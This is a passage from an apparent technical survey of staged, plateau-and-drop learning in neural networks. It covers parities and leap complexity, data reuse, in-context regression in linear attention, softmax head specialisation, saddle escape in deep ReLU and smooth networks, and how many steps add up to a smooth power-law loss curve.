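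Their simulations worked without these changes. In one, they trained both layers of a 300-neuron network at a constant learning rate, with d = 100 input coordinates, each ±1. The target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, which gives leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The test error fell in four stages. The network learned x₁ in roughly d (100) training steps, each of the next two products in roughly d³ (a million), and the last in roughly d⁴ (a hundred million).

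They also trained five-layer networks on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ with 50, 100, 200 and 400 inputs, and the plateaus became more pronounced as the number of inputs grew. In another experiment, with 500 Gaussian inputs, a network stalled on x₁³ − 3x₁, but adding x₁ to the target removed the plateau. Adding a simple term can therefore make a target easier to learn, even if the new target looks harder.

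### Hidden progress on parities

A network learning a lone product of inputs has an error no better than chance for most of training. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that SGD gradually amplifies the relevant weights during this period, because the gradient is larger for relevant inputs than for irrelevant ones. The paper therefore rejected the explanation that the network searches at random until it happens on the right inputs.

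In the equations above for x₁x₂x₃, a relevant weight changes at a rate of about 1/d, while an irrelevant weight such as w₄ changes at a rate of c₅w₁w₂w₃w₄, or about 1/d². With 100 inputs and all constants set to 1, the three relevant weights start at 0.1 and follow 1/(10 − t). Their product determines how strongly the neuron's output correlates with the target. By time 5 the weights have doubled, but their product has only risen from 0.001 to 0.008. By time 9, the weights and their product have all reached 1.

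Barak and colleagues measured the distance between the weights and their starting values and found that it increased while the loss was flat. Unlike the silent alignment of linear networks, this movement lasts for most of the plateau, however small the starting weights are. An observer could compute the distance from saved weights without knowing the target. They could also identify the relevant inputs from the weights that moved most, but only because each input here is a meaningful feature.

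Testing what the hidden neurons can already compute would be less useful, because the weights change before the network's features become useful. For Gaussian inputs and networks with at most about log d neurons, Abbe and colleagues proved that if first-layer training stops too early, by a factor that is a power of log d, no choice of output weights can fit the lone product to any useful degree.

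### When the features are hidden directions

With Gaussian inputs, the relevant features can be directions that mix many inputs, so the leap depends on the choice of axes. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has leap one in its original coordinates. In terms of u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, it becomes √2u + (u² − v²)/2. The leap is now two because v appears only as a square. Rotating Gaussian inputs does not change their distribution, so a network that starts with random weights does not favour the original axes. Abbe and colleagues therefore propose using the largest leap over all rotations.

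The same split between an easy sum and a harder difference explains a plateau in a two-neuron ReLU network. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-neuron student trained to imitate a two-neuron teacher whose weight vectors are at most 90 degrees apart. The direction halfway between the teacher's vectors has leap one, and the direction of their difference has leap two. As in Saad and Solla's account, when the student starts with small weights, its neurons first become alike, here near a saddle in the halfway direction, and then each matches one teacher neuron.

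Li, Wu and colleagues proved this for ordinary gradient flow on the average loss over all possible inputs, without layer-by-layer training or modified gradients. They also proved that when both student neurons have nonzero weights, every point with zero gradient is either a perfect solution or a saddle. For teacher vectors at right angles, their formulas imply that the loss falls from 0.659 to 0.089 before the neurons separate and take on different roles, so the separation accounts for only 13 per cent of the total improvement.

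### Reusing the training data

The plateaus predicted by the leap depend on using each example only once. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that reusing examples would reduce the number needed to about d^(Leap/2) or d, whichever is larger. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) disproved this in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* by showing that, for many targets, two gradient steps on the same batch of about d examples are enough to find the relevant directions, whatever the leap.

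The first step moves the weights by an amount that depends on each example's label, y. When the network sees the same example again, its output already depends on y, so the second gradient includes nonlinear functions of y. For example, suppose y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input along the hidden direction. The average of yz is zero, so one pass gives no immediate signal. But the average of y³z is 324, so a gradient that contains y³ points along the hidden direction.

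Dandi and colleagues tested this target with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples. A single ReLU neuron partly aligned with the hidden direction after two steps on the same batch, but learned nothing when every step used a new batch.

Reuse gives no such shortcut if the target stays the same when z changes sign, because no function of y can then correlate with z. The same is true of the product x₁x₂x₃, because changing the signs of any two of its inputs leaves the product the same. *The Generative Leap* (2025) revises the leap to account for functions of the label. The revised leap determines how many examples efficient algorithms need.

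### A threshold for leaving the plateau

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (February 2026), Montanari and Wang analyzed the directions that reusing examples does not quickly reveal. They studied two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, using the same n examples at every step, with n/d fixed as n and d grow. They call a direction hard if its average value, given the label and the other relevant directions, is always zero. For a typical target that treats two features z₁ and z₂ identically, the direction z₁ + z₂ is easy and z₁ − z₂ is hard.

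Dandi and colleagues, among others, had already shown that gradient descent can find the easy directions in a number of steps that does not grow with d. Montanari and Wang proved that the weights stay almost at right angles to the hard directions for any such number of steps. By then the gradient is small, and further progress depends on the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The loss curves downward along any eigenvector of the Hessian with a negative eigenvalue.

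Montanari and Wang derived a threshold for n/d, written δ_NN, which depends on the target, the network and the training method. Above it, the Hessian develops an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly along the hard directions. Below it, none of the lowest eigenvectors contains information about those directions. They proved this change in the Hessian, but the claim that gradient descent later follows the eigenvector out of the plateau is still a hypothesis, supported by a heuristic argument and simulations.

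One simulation trained a single neuron on the target z², for which the only relevant direction is hard. The theory predicts a threshold of about 6 examples per input dimension, and the success rates for 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions closely matched this prediction. A specially designed algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per dimension, so ordinary training is far from optimal for this target.

The theory also offers an explanation for grokking. In a run with 5,000 inputs and 17.5 examples per input, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its starting value. The neuron aligned with the hidden direction only later, and the gap between the two losses closed. The delay grows as the number of examples per input, n/d, falls toward the threshold.

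The Hessian's negative eigenvalue gives an auditor a more specific warning than the loss does. The auditor can calculate it from the current weights and the training data, and its eigenvector partly reveals the next feature before the network learns it. In the theorem's simplified setting, the auditor can also use the Hessian to distinguish a plateau that should end from one with too little data to end this way.

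A network can sometimes learn several hard directions in a single stage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, proved that a two-layer network can find all the relevant directions in one phase from only slightly more than d examples. They train the first layer on reused data, then the second layer. Training the first layer amplifies all the relevant directions together. It must run long enough to remove the noise but stop before every neuron points along the strongest direction. Their proof excludes targets that still have a staircase structure after allowing for functions of the label.

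### Correlated inputs

The leap analysis also assumes independent inputs. Suppose x₂ and x₃ are equal more often than not, so that their product averages ρ instead of zero. For the target x₁x₂x₃, w₁ then starts growing at a rate of about c₁ρ, however many irrelevant inputs there are. Once w₁ is large, only a leap of two remains, so training avoids the long wait for a leap of three.

Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, found a similar effect when the relevant structure is in the inputs themselves. A neuron trained by online SGD normally needs very many examples to find directions that show up only in higher-order statistics of the inputs. It needs far fewer if the variable along such a direction is correlated with one along an easier direction. They proved this for a single neuron and confirmed it in simulations of two-layer networks. Such correlations can shorten a plateau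 even when the network still learns the easier direction first.

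## Attention models that acquire heads or ranks one at a time

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use attention to move information between positions in a sequence of tokens. For text, the tokens are words or pieces of words, and each is represented by a vector. An attention head multiplies each vector by three trainable matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. For each token, the head compares the token's query with the keys of the others, turns the scores into weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A layer adds up the outputs of several heads. Most transformers compute the weights with softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of these exponentials. Linear attention uses the scores directly as weights.

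Like a deep linear network, an attention head multiplies several sets of trainable weights together and has a saddle where all of them are zero. The number of learning stages that follow depends on how the weights are arranged.

### Regression from examples in the context

In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained linear attention on a task that tests in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the input without changing any weights. Each sequence contains N pairs of an input x and its answer y = w·x, followed by a new input x_q whose answer the model must predict. The vector w is different in every sequence, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

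Let β be the average of yx over the example pairs. If each head has one key vector k and one query vector q, the model's prediction is a sum over heads of

v (β·k)(q·x_q)

where v is the head's value weight. (The full model has some further weights, which start at zero and stay there.)

The solution is easiest to see along the principal components of the inputs, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by the inputs' variance along them. If component d has variance λ_d, then with many examples the corresponding entry of β is close to λ_d w_d. A head whose key and query both point along this component, and whose three weights multiply to 1/λ_d, therefore contributes about w_d x_d to the prediction, which is that component's share of the correct answer.

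### One component per drop

In the main simulation, the inputs had four components with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model had four heads and received 31 example pairs. Starting from small weights, the loss fell in four abrupt drops. At each drop, one head grew and its key and query turned toward the next component. The table gives the loss levels from Zhang and colleagues' formula, which matched the simulated plateaus.

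| Components learned | Prediction with many examples | Loss with 31 examples | Loss with unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | w₁x₁ | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 3 | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 4 | w·x_q | 0.14 | 0 |

With unlimited examples, the loss at each plateau is the sum of the variances of the components not yet learned. With N examples, learning component d lowers the loss by λ_d / (1 + (1 + V/λ_d)/N), where λ_d is the variance of component d and V is the total variance of all components.

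At each plateau, the model approximately carries out principal component regression, which is ordinary regression restricted to the first few principal components. The weights store the components, and the model estimates only the entries of w from the context. Each drop in the loss adds one more component to the regression.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the model has a resting point for every subset of the components, which makes 16 in this example. Training visited only the five in the table. To explain the order, they assumed that one head changes at a time and that its value weight, key and query have equal lengths. With many examples, the value weight then follows

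dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³v⁵.

As in a three-layer linear network, the wait is inversely proportional to the starting size. It is also inversely proportional to λ², so from the same start a head takes 16 times as long to learn the component with variance 0.1 as the one with variance 0.4. The solution of this equation closely matched the simulations, but it rests on an approximate assumption, so the order of the saddles has not been proved.

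Random differences between heads also help to separate the steps, because heads compete to grow first, as the neurons did in modular addition. In their later study of several architectures, Zhang and colleagues therefore predicted that adding heads would shorten the plateaus, since the largest starting weights would be closer together. They also predicted that plateaus would remain even if all the components were equally strong. Simulations confirmed both predictions. In a two-layer linear network, by contrast, equal strengths remove every plateau except the first.

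### The same ability in a single drop

Theorists often replace the key and query matrices of a head with one merged matrix, since the attention scores depend only on the product of the two. Zhang and colleagues found that the loss of the merged model has a single plateau followed by a single drop. The merged model ended with the same regression as the model with separate matrices, but its training did not plateau at solutions with only some of the components.

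This happens because merging the key and query weights into one matrix U makes the prediction a sum of terms v β·(Ux_q). This is a two-layer linear network with one output, whose inputs are all the products of an entry of β and an entry of x_q. Such a network has only one mode to learn, so its only saddle is at zero. While the weights are small, U grows along all four components at once, in proportion to their squared variances. Once v is large, every component receives a gradient proportional to its own remaining error. With separate key and query weights, each new component still needs a key and a query to grow from almost nothing.

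Practical transformers lie between these extremes, because each head has several key and query vectors. Zhang and colleagues tested this with eight components, giving each head R pairs of key and query vectors that shared one value weight. With R = 1 there were eight plateaus. With R = 2 there were four clear ones, after 0, 2, 4 and 6 components, and with R = 4 there were two, after 0 and 4. A head takes a long time to learn its first component because its value weight must grow. Its other pairs then grow quickly because the value weight is already large.

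A model can learn the same regression in eight, four, two or one steps, so the ability alone does not determine the number of steps. A single drop in the loss therefore does not show that the model learned only one thing.

The optimizer can change the steps too. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the model with separate weights using sharpness-aware minimization. This method computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights. They showed that, to a first approximation, the saddles stay the same. In their simulations, the model learned the components at a more even pace than under gradient descent. Their approximate equation explains little of this. Every term in it is multiplied by λ², so a component with a quarter of the variance would still take at least 16 times as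 long to learn from the same start.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated both experiments with softmax. The loss again dropped once in the merged model and several times in the model with separate rank-one weights, with much slower progress between drops. The paper gives no theory for these runs.

### Softmax heads that start on the same pattern

Merging the key and query does not always remove the stages. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with three softmax heads to predict the next token from the previous 12. These positions formed three groups of four, and each group influenced the next token through its own matrix and with a different strength.

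By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the strongest group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. During training, the model's predictions first came close to those of a transformer that could see only four positions, then to those of one that could see eight.

The stages persisted when Yüksel and colleagues merged the key and query matrices. A likely reason is that no single head can solve this task, whereas one merged head can completely solve the regression task. A softmax head produces one weighting of the positions and applies one value matrix to the result, but the three groups need three different matrices.

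The number of stages also depended on the data. When all the groups were equally strong, the model learned one pattern first and then the other two together. With smaller training sets it completed fewer stages, and with 600 samples it gave the third group very little weight. Heads that started exactly identical stayed identical, so they learned only the first pattern.

While a head moving to a new group still attends partly to the first group, its changing value matrix adds an unwanted term to the prediction. The other heads cancel this term by changing their value matrices in the opposite direction. Comparing checkpoints from before and during the move would therefore show changes in every head, although only one is acquiring a new attention pattern.

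Yüksel and colleagues analysed a simpler regression version, with uncorrelated inputs and attention that depends only on position. They proved that identical heads converge to the strongest pattern under suitable starting conditions, and that nearly identical heads stay close to the same path for a while. If a head then starts to move toward the second pattern, it learns that pattern, provided the other heads adjust much faster. These results describe parts of the sequence but do not prove that a random start leads from each part to the next.

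For a different task, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, proved how heads begin to separate from a random start under SGD. Their model must pick out the one token in a sequence that carries a signal, when every token is a noisy vector with D entries. All the heads first align with the signal's average direction, in a time that does not grow with D, and begin to differ only after a time proportional to ln D. In a simulation with D = 10,000, these times were about 1 and 10. As in Saad and Solla's student network, the delay occurs because the differences between heads start out tiny when D is large. The proof assumes that the signal's average and the starting weights are small, and each head has only one trained vector, with the attention values held fixed.

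### Solutions that use part of the context

Language modeling has a natural series of partial solutions, because a model can predict the next token from no previous tokens, from the last one, from the last two, and so on. Suppose a sequence begins a b c c b a b. A unigram estimate uses only token counts, so it predicts b with probability 3/7. A bigram estimate uses the tokens that followed each earlier b, so it predicts c or a with equal probability. A trigram estimate uses the token that followed the earlier "a b", so it predicts c. In general, an n-gram estimate uses the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last n − 1 tokens.

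In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied sequences that each follow their own random rule, so the model has to count n-grams within the context. In their two-layer softmax transformer, the first-layer heads can copy earlier tokens, and the second layer finds earlier positions with a matching history. A bigram estimate needs only one first-layer head, and the others can output zero.

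They prove that such partial solutions are nearly stationary, meaning the gradient there is close to zero. The gradient for each weight is the average of the prediction error times that weight's effect on the prediction. At the bigram solution, this effect depends only on the sequence's rule and its last token. The error also depends on earlier tokens, but for a given rule and last token it averages to zero. The switched-off heads contribute no gradient either. The second layer ignores their output, so changing either layer alone has no effect, just as changing one weight has no effect at the origin of the two-weight network.

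The gradient vanishes only as the sequences become infinitely long and the attention weights infinitely large. The theorem also does not show that training reaches these points, or how it would leave them. Under some further assumptions, the same argument applies to solutions that match only the token two places back. These solutions are just as good as bigram estimates when the rules are drawn uniformly at random. The gradient condition alone is therefore not enough to predict which partial solution comes first.

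Experiments provide evidence that training visits some of these solutions. Varre and colleagues trained the model with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, on trigram sequences of length 32 with five possible tokens. At first, both first-layer heads attended evenly to all previous tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the last token, and the model behaved like a bigram estimator. One head then switched to the second-to-last token. The drop in loss coincided with a new computation visible in the attention weights.

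Attention patterns can also be temporary. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single softmax head with full, separate key and query matrices, trained together with the layers before and after it. In its data, each token either repeats the previous one or is drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

When training starts from very small weights, the outer layers learn first, because the gradient on the attention weights vanishes faster near zero. The model approaches a saddle where it predicts each token's overall frequency, whatever the input. Near this saddle, the attention weights start to grow, and every token attends increasingly to the most frequent one. This growth changes the token vectors, which weakens the focus on the most frequent token again. Finally, small differences in frequency between the rarer tokens let the model begin to distinguish them.

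In an experiment with four tokens, attention to the most frequent token rose between steps 350 and 550, and then fell for the other three. The same small model showed a similar rise and fall on two collections of English text. Weights saved midway through would show a pattern that largely disappears later. Chen and colleagues derived what happens near each resting point, but relied on simulations for the path between these points.

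### Transformers whose weights gain rank

The most complete theorem for softmax attention applies to transformers with any number of layers and heads, but only if their attention matrices are diagonal. Each coordinate of a token's vector then has its own key, query, value and output weight. The network depends on these weights only through the products key times query and value times output, just as a diagonal linear network depends only on products of its weights.

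*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* proves that if all these weights start at a small scale α and the other layers stay fixed, training proceeds in stages whose duration is proportional to ln(1/α). At most one product becomes active in each stage, so one key-query or value-output matrix in one head gains at most one rank. In a simulation with a single head, some of these steps were already visible at α = 0.01.

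The theorem holds only if no two products activate at the same time. Each resting point must be a strict local minimum with respect to the weights already active, and small disturbances must not change where the next drop leads. The theorem also excludes ReLU units. It covers the usual loss for classification and language modelling only with an added penalty on large weights, because without one the weights can keep growing forever.

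The table compares the theoretical results on attention.

| Work | Softmax | Attention weights | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Merged, or separate key and query | The resting points |
| Yüksel and colleagues | Yes | Scores depend on position only | Parts of the sequence, in a simplified task |
| Sagitova and colleagues | Yes | One vector per head, fixed values | The shared phase and the start of specialisation |
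| Varre and colleagues | Yes | First-layer scores depend on position only, fixed values in the second layer | Partial solutions are nearly stationary |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Full key and query matrices, one head | Behaviour near individual resting points |
| *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* | Yes | Diagonal, any number of heads and layers | Every stage, under assumptions about the path |

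None of these proofs covers the whole training path of softmax attention with several heads and full weight matrices. They also apply to gradient flow, or to SGD with steps small enough to approximate it, whereas engineers usually train transformers with Adam.

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* also reports experiments without these restrictions. Vision transformers were trained on three standard image classification datasets and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, with Adam updating all layers. Because the starting weights were of ordinary size and already had high rank, the paper measures the rank of the change in the key-query and value-output matrices since the start of training. This rank grew gradually and stayed low compared with that of the starting matrices. In a six-layer vision transformer, smaller starting weights led to a lower final rank.

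These experiments support the claim that attention weights gain rank during ordinary training, but they are weak evidence that the rank rises in separate steps. The main plots show the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.11, which rises smoothly to 2 as the weaker value grows to 3. The plots also average over all the heads in a layer, so the gradual curves could come from heads that each jump at a different time, or from many modes that grow smoothly together.

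## Deep nonlinear networks leaving their first plateau

The theories in the earlier sections mostly handle either depth or nonlinearity, but ordinary deep networks have both. Theorists can now predict how long some of these networks stay on their first plateau, and partly what they learn as they leave it, but have proved much less about later plateaus.

### Why the linear methods fail

Jacot and colleagues handled the flat saddle at the origin of deep linear networks with a higher-order approximation of the loss. ReLU networks have no such polynomial approximation, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

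In the two-weight network, a² − b² stays constant during training. A matrix version of this law holds for deep linear networks, so layers that start small and nearly equal grow together, and a single number can describe them all. Most nonlinear activation functions do not preserve this balance between layers, which also makes deep nonlinear networks harder to analyze.

Rawal and DeWeese calculated how badly it breaks for smooth functions. Take one hidden neuron that computes bσ(ax), and write z for ax and e for the remaining error. Gradient flow gives

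d(b²)/dt = 2 × the average of e·b·σ(z)

d(a²)/dt = 2 × the average of e·b·zσ′(z).

The two rates differ because b multiplies the output of σ, while a multiplies its input. The difference b² − a² therefore drifts at a rate set by

zσ′(z) − σ(z).

This expression is zero if doubling the input of σ always doubles its output, as in a linear network. For tanh, it is about −2z³/3 when z is small. Its magnitude falls from 45 per cent of σ(z) at z = 1 to only 0.7 per cent at z = 0.1. Because z is small near the saddle, the layers stay almost balanced there. Rawal and DeWeese proved a version of this identity for smooth networks of any depth and width, and showed that the drift stays negligible until the network has left the saddle.

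### Counting the small layers

With the balance law nearly intact, the escape reduces to the growth of one number. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the others start at ordinary size. The gradient for each small layer contains the product of the other r − 1 small layers, so their common size w follows

dw/dt ≈ κΓw^(r−1).

Here κ collects the effect of the ordinary-sized layers, which barely change during the escape. Γ measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs, and doubling it halves the time spent on the plateau. It is the length of the vector obtained by averaging the product of the target and the input over the data.

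The table gives the time that w takes to reach 0.1 when κΓ = 1.

| Small layers | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 | Growth as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | none |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | ln(1/ε) |
| 3 | 90 | 990 | 1/ε |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 1/ε² |

These are the escape laws of deep linear networks, with the number of small layers in place of the total depth. Total depth, width and the choice of activation function affect only the constant factor in the escape time. For example, the wait in a ten-layer network grows logarithmically in 1/ε if only the first two layers start small, but like ε⁻⁸ if all ten do.

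The theorem covers gradient flow on squared error, for networks with one output and a smooth activation that is zero at zero and has a positive slope there. It also requires the network's initial output to correlate positively with the linear part of the target. Reversing the sign of the last layer reverses this correlation, so only half of the random starts drawn from a symmetric distribution qualify. The other half may well escape the plateau too, as the two-weight network does from almost any start with weights of opposite sign.

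Rawal and DeWeese tested the law on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. They measured Γ from the data and fixed the unknown constant with a single MNIST run. The formula then closely predicted the escape times for other starting scales and targets, including on CIFAR-10. Further tests with ordinary gradient descent and SGD also agreed with the predictions.

### Several features in one departure

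Rawal and DeWeese also asked whether a target made of several nonlinear features produces one departure or several. Their target is a sum of terms β_kσ(v_k·x), where v_k is an input direction and β_k is the feature's strength. While the weights are small, the network is almost linear and can respond only to the linear part of each feature. With a single output, these linear parts add up to one vector. The first-layer weights turn toward this vector, and the network's correlations with the features then grow in fixed proportion to one another.

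Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and two orthogonal features have strengths 3 and 1. The network's correlations with these features stay in the ratio 3 to 1 throughout its departure from the plateau. In a linear network with a separate output for each feature, the same strengths would produce two separate steps.

Features can also cancel. For two features of equal strength, Γ is proportional to the length of v₁ + v₂, which is 1.41 when the directions are at right angles and 0.17 when they are 170 degrees apart. The wait is therefore about eight times longer in the second case. Over 18 test conditions, predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8 per cent on average, compared with 49 per cent for predictions that added up the features' individual strengths.

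The single departure comes from having one output and would occur without any nonlinearity, since a linear network with one output also has only one mode to learn. When the network leaves the saddle, it computes something close to a linear function of the inputs and has not learned the nonlinear features. That function may still account for most of the improvement. For tanh features at right angles and independent Gaussian inputs, the best linear function removes 93 per cent of the starting loss, which leaves 7 per cent for any later stages that separate the features.

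The result is also compatible with the staircases discussed in an earlier section. When the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with independent ±1 inputs, x₁ is the only input correlated with it, so the first departure involves x₁ alone. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, Γ is zero and the theory makes no prediction.

After the network leaves the plateau, the small layers have grown mainly along one direction, and their components in other directions may still be tiny. Rawal and DeWeese note that the nonlinear remainder could later use these directions, possibly after further delays. Their analysis cannot simply restart there, because the layers are no longer uniformly small. With several outputs, the correlation between targets and inputs is a matrix with several modes, and they leave open whether the features would then emerge in stages.

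### The low-rank bias of deep ReLU networks

ReLU networks need a different argument. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input) multiplies its output by 2^L. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, used this property to separate the size n of the weights from their direction. Near the origin, the direction changes at a rate proportional to n^(L−2) and the size at a rate proportional to n^(L−1). When n is small, the direction therefore settles first, as in silent alignment. Each direction in which the weights can settle has an escape speed, and the optimal direction is the one with the highest speed.

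In the optimal direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one. A layer with limited weight norm weakens any signal that it spreads over several directions. Adding layers never lowers the best possible escape speed, so the total weakening must stay bounded however deep the network is, and most layers can spread the signal only slightly. Once one layer's activity is nearly rank one, all later layers are nearly rank one. They are also nearly linear, because the signal they receive has almost no negative values for ReLU to remove.

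Bantzis and colleagues summarise the result by stating that the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which is a factor of 2 in layer 16. The theorem itself contains a data-dependent constant that can make the guarantee very weak. If the optimal speed is half the largest value possible for inputs and errors of the given size, the bound rules out nothing before about layer 450. The theorem describes a trend with depth, and the evidence for networks of ordinary depth comes from experiments.

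In the main experiment, a six-layer network with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer learned to classify MNIST digits from small random weights. Training passed two distinct saddles. After the first, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant singular value had appeared by the end of training. The learning rate fell as the weights grew, so the first plateau took up less of the run than it would have at a constant rate. The plateaus were less distinct in a four-layer network, which led Bantzis and colleagues to suggest that ReLU networks may need depth as well as small weights to learn in clear stages.

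### A first step that needs four neurons

The first layers can have rank above one even in the optimal escape direction. Bantzis and colleagues constructed an example with a three-layer network and eight evenly spaced points on a circle, labelled alternately +1 and −1. If every layer has rank one, the best escape speed is 0.414. A faster direction, with speed 0.5, has a rank-two first layer with four neurons that respond to right, left, up and down. Together they compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which the next layer passes through another ReLU.

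In a deep linear network, the first departure always adds a single mode. Here it would add a small circuit whose four neurons grow together, so there would again be fewer steps than parts. To check whether gradient descent finds such directions, Bantzis and colleagues ran it on the approximate loss near the origin while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. Wider networks more often found a direction with a speed above 0.414. This may not hold in general, because finding the optimal direction can be computationally intractable even for shallow networks. The low-rank theorem applies only if training finds the optimal direction.

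Bantzis and colleagues propose using bottleneck rank to describe later stages. A function's bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which it can be written as one function followed by another, with only k numbers passed between them. The circle example has bottleneck rank one despite its rank-two first layer, because a single number passes from the second layer to the output. They conjecture that deep ReLU networks visit saddles of increasing bottleneck rank, as deep linear networks are thought to visit saddles of increasing rank.

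The second dominant singular value in the MNIST experiment fits this conjecture. However, the bottleneck rank of a function with one output can never exceed one, because the output is a single number. The rank therefore cannot count the stages of a network that learns a staircase function, for example. The conjecture could distinguish later stages only in networks with several outputs.

A proof would also need to show that the nearly rank-one layers remain so until the next saddle. In linear networks, the matrix balance law guarantees this. ReLU networks in general satisfy only a weaker law, which keeps constant the difference between the squared norms of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. This law does not prevent the rank from rising.

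### The saddle after the origin

In *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, Kumar and Haupt analyze training up to the next saddle. They consider networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. They also require continuous gradients, which excludes ReLU but allows its square.

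Their theorem compares two training runs that start from small weights. The first starts in an arbitrary direction, and the second starts in the direction where the first will settle. If that direction meets a stability condition, the two runs leave the origin along almost the same path. If the second run ends at a saddle, the first passes arbitrarily close to that saddle when its starting weights are small enough.

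One of the paper's examples has the loss (w₁² − 4)² + (w₂² − 1)². If both weights start at about 0.0007, w₁ reaches half its final value of 2 at time 0.46, and the path approaches the saddle at (2, 0). The path then leaves the saddle, and w₂ reaches half its final value of 1 at time 1.68. The comparison run starts with w₂ exactly zero, so it converges to (2, 0) and never leaves. The theorem therefore doesn't describe the departure from (2, 0).

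Kumar and Haupt also proved that neurons whose weights vanish in the early direction remain inactive until the next saddle. They illustrated this with a network of 50 squared neurons learning to imitate a network of two. Just before the loss first dropped, only some of the weights had grown, and the same pattern remained at the next saddle, 5,000 steps later. In such a network, weights saved late in the first plateau could show which neurons will contribute to the coming drop.

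### Later saddles and neuron pursuit

At a later saddle, some neurons are active and the rest have tiny weights. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt show that the time to escape such a saddle can follow a different law from the time to escape the origin. A new neuron can connect to neurons that are already active in the neighbouring layers, so only its own incoming and outgoing weights have to grow.

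In a three-layer network whose hidden neurons square their inputs, the output near the origin contains seven small factors, and the time the weights need to settle on a direction grows like 1/δ⁵, where δ is their starting size. At a later saddle, the leading effect of a new neuron contains only three small factors, and the time grows like 1/δ. This agrees with Rawal and DeWeese's finding that only the small parts of a network cause the delay. It also suggests that later plateaus could be much shorter than the first, although nobody has determined how close training comes to the later saddles.

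This shortcut is unavailable in some problems, including deep matrix factorisation, where adding a neuron to the existing ones has no leading-order effect on the loss. Higher-order terms then determine what grows. Jacot and colleagues met the same difficulty at the rank-one saddle of a deep linear network.

Neuron pursuit is a training algorithm based on this picture. It starts with a network of one neuron per layer and trains it by gradient descent. It then adds a neuron, choosing its layer and starting weights, retrains the whole network, and repeats. Kumar and Haupt report experiments in which the algorithm learns successfully. This shows that a network can be built up this way, but ordinary training need not follow the same sequence.

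Kumar and Haupt's theorem about later saddles assumes that training has arrived close to one, and that the active neurons are at a local minimum of their own loss that meets a further technical condition. It covers neurons that apply a plain power, such as the square, but it covers powers of ReLU only from the fourth upward. The direction of the inactive neurons' weights on arrival affects what those neurons learn next, and Kumar and Haupt have no way to determine it. In their experiments, gradient descent left such saddles and approached others of the same kind, but they could not prove that this always happens.

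## Networks with very many features, where steps merge into smooth curves

Most networks in the earlier sections had only a few modes, frequencies or neurons to learn, so each could produce its own step in the loss. Large models learn far more features, and their training loss often follows a smooth power law, proportional to a negative power of training time. Abrupt learning can still produce such a curve, because the sum of many small steps looks smooth.

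### From steps to a power law

Suppose feature k switches on at time k^a and removes an amount k^(−(1+b)) of the loss, with a and b positive. By time t, the network has learned the features up to k = t^(1/a). The remaining loss is the sum of k^(−(1+b)) over all later features, and replacing the sum with an integral gives

remaining loss ≈ (1/b) t^(−b/a).

The table shows the case a = b = 1, where feature k switches on at time k and removes 1/k² from the loss. The last column replaces each step with a gradual decline, so feature k contributes e^(−t/k)/k² to the loss at time t.

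| Time | 3 features, steps | 1,000 features, steps | 1,000 features, gradual declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.361 | 1.644 | 1.644 |
| 1 | 0.361 | 0.644 | 0.845 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.394 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.337 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |

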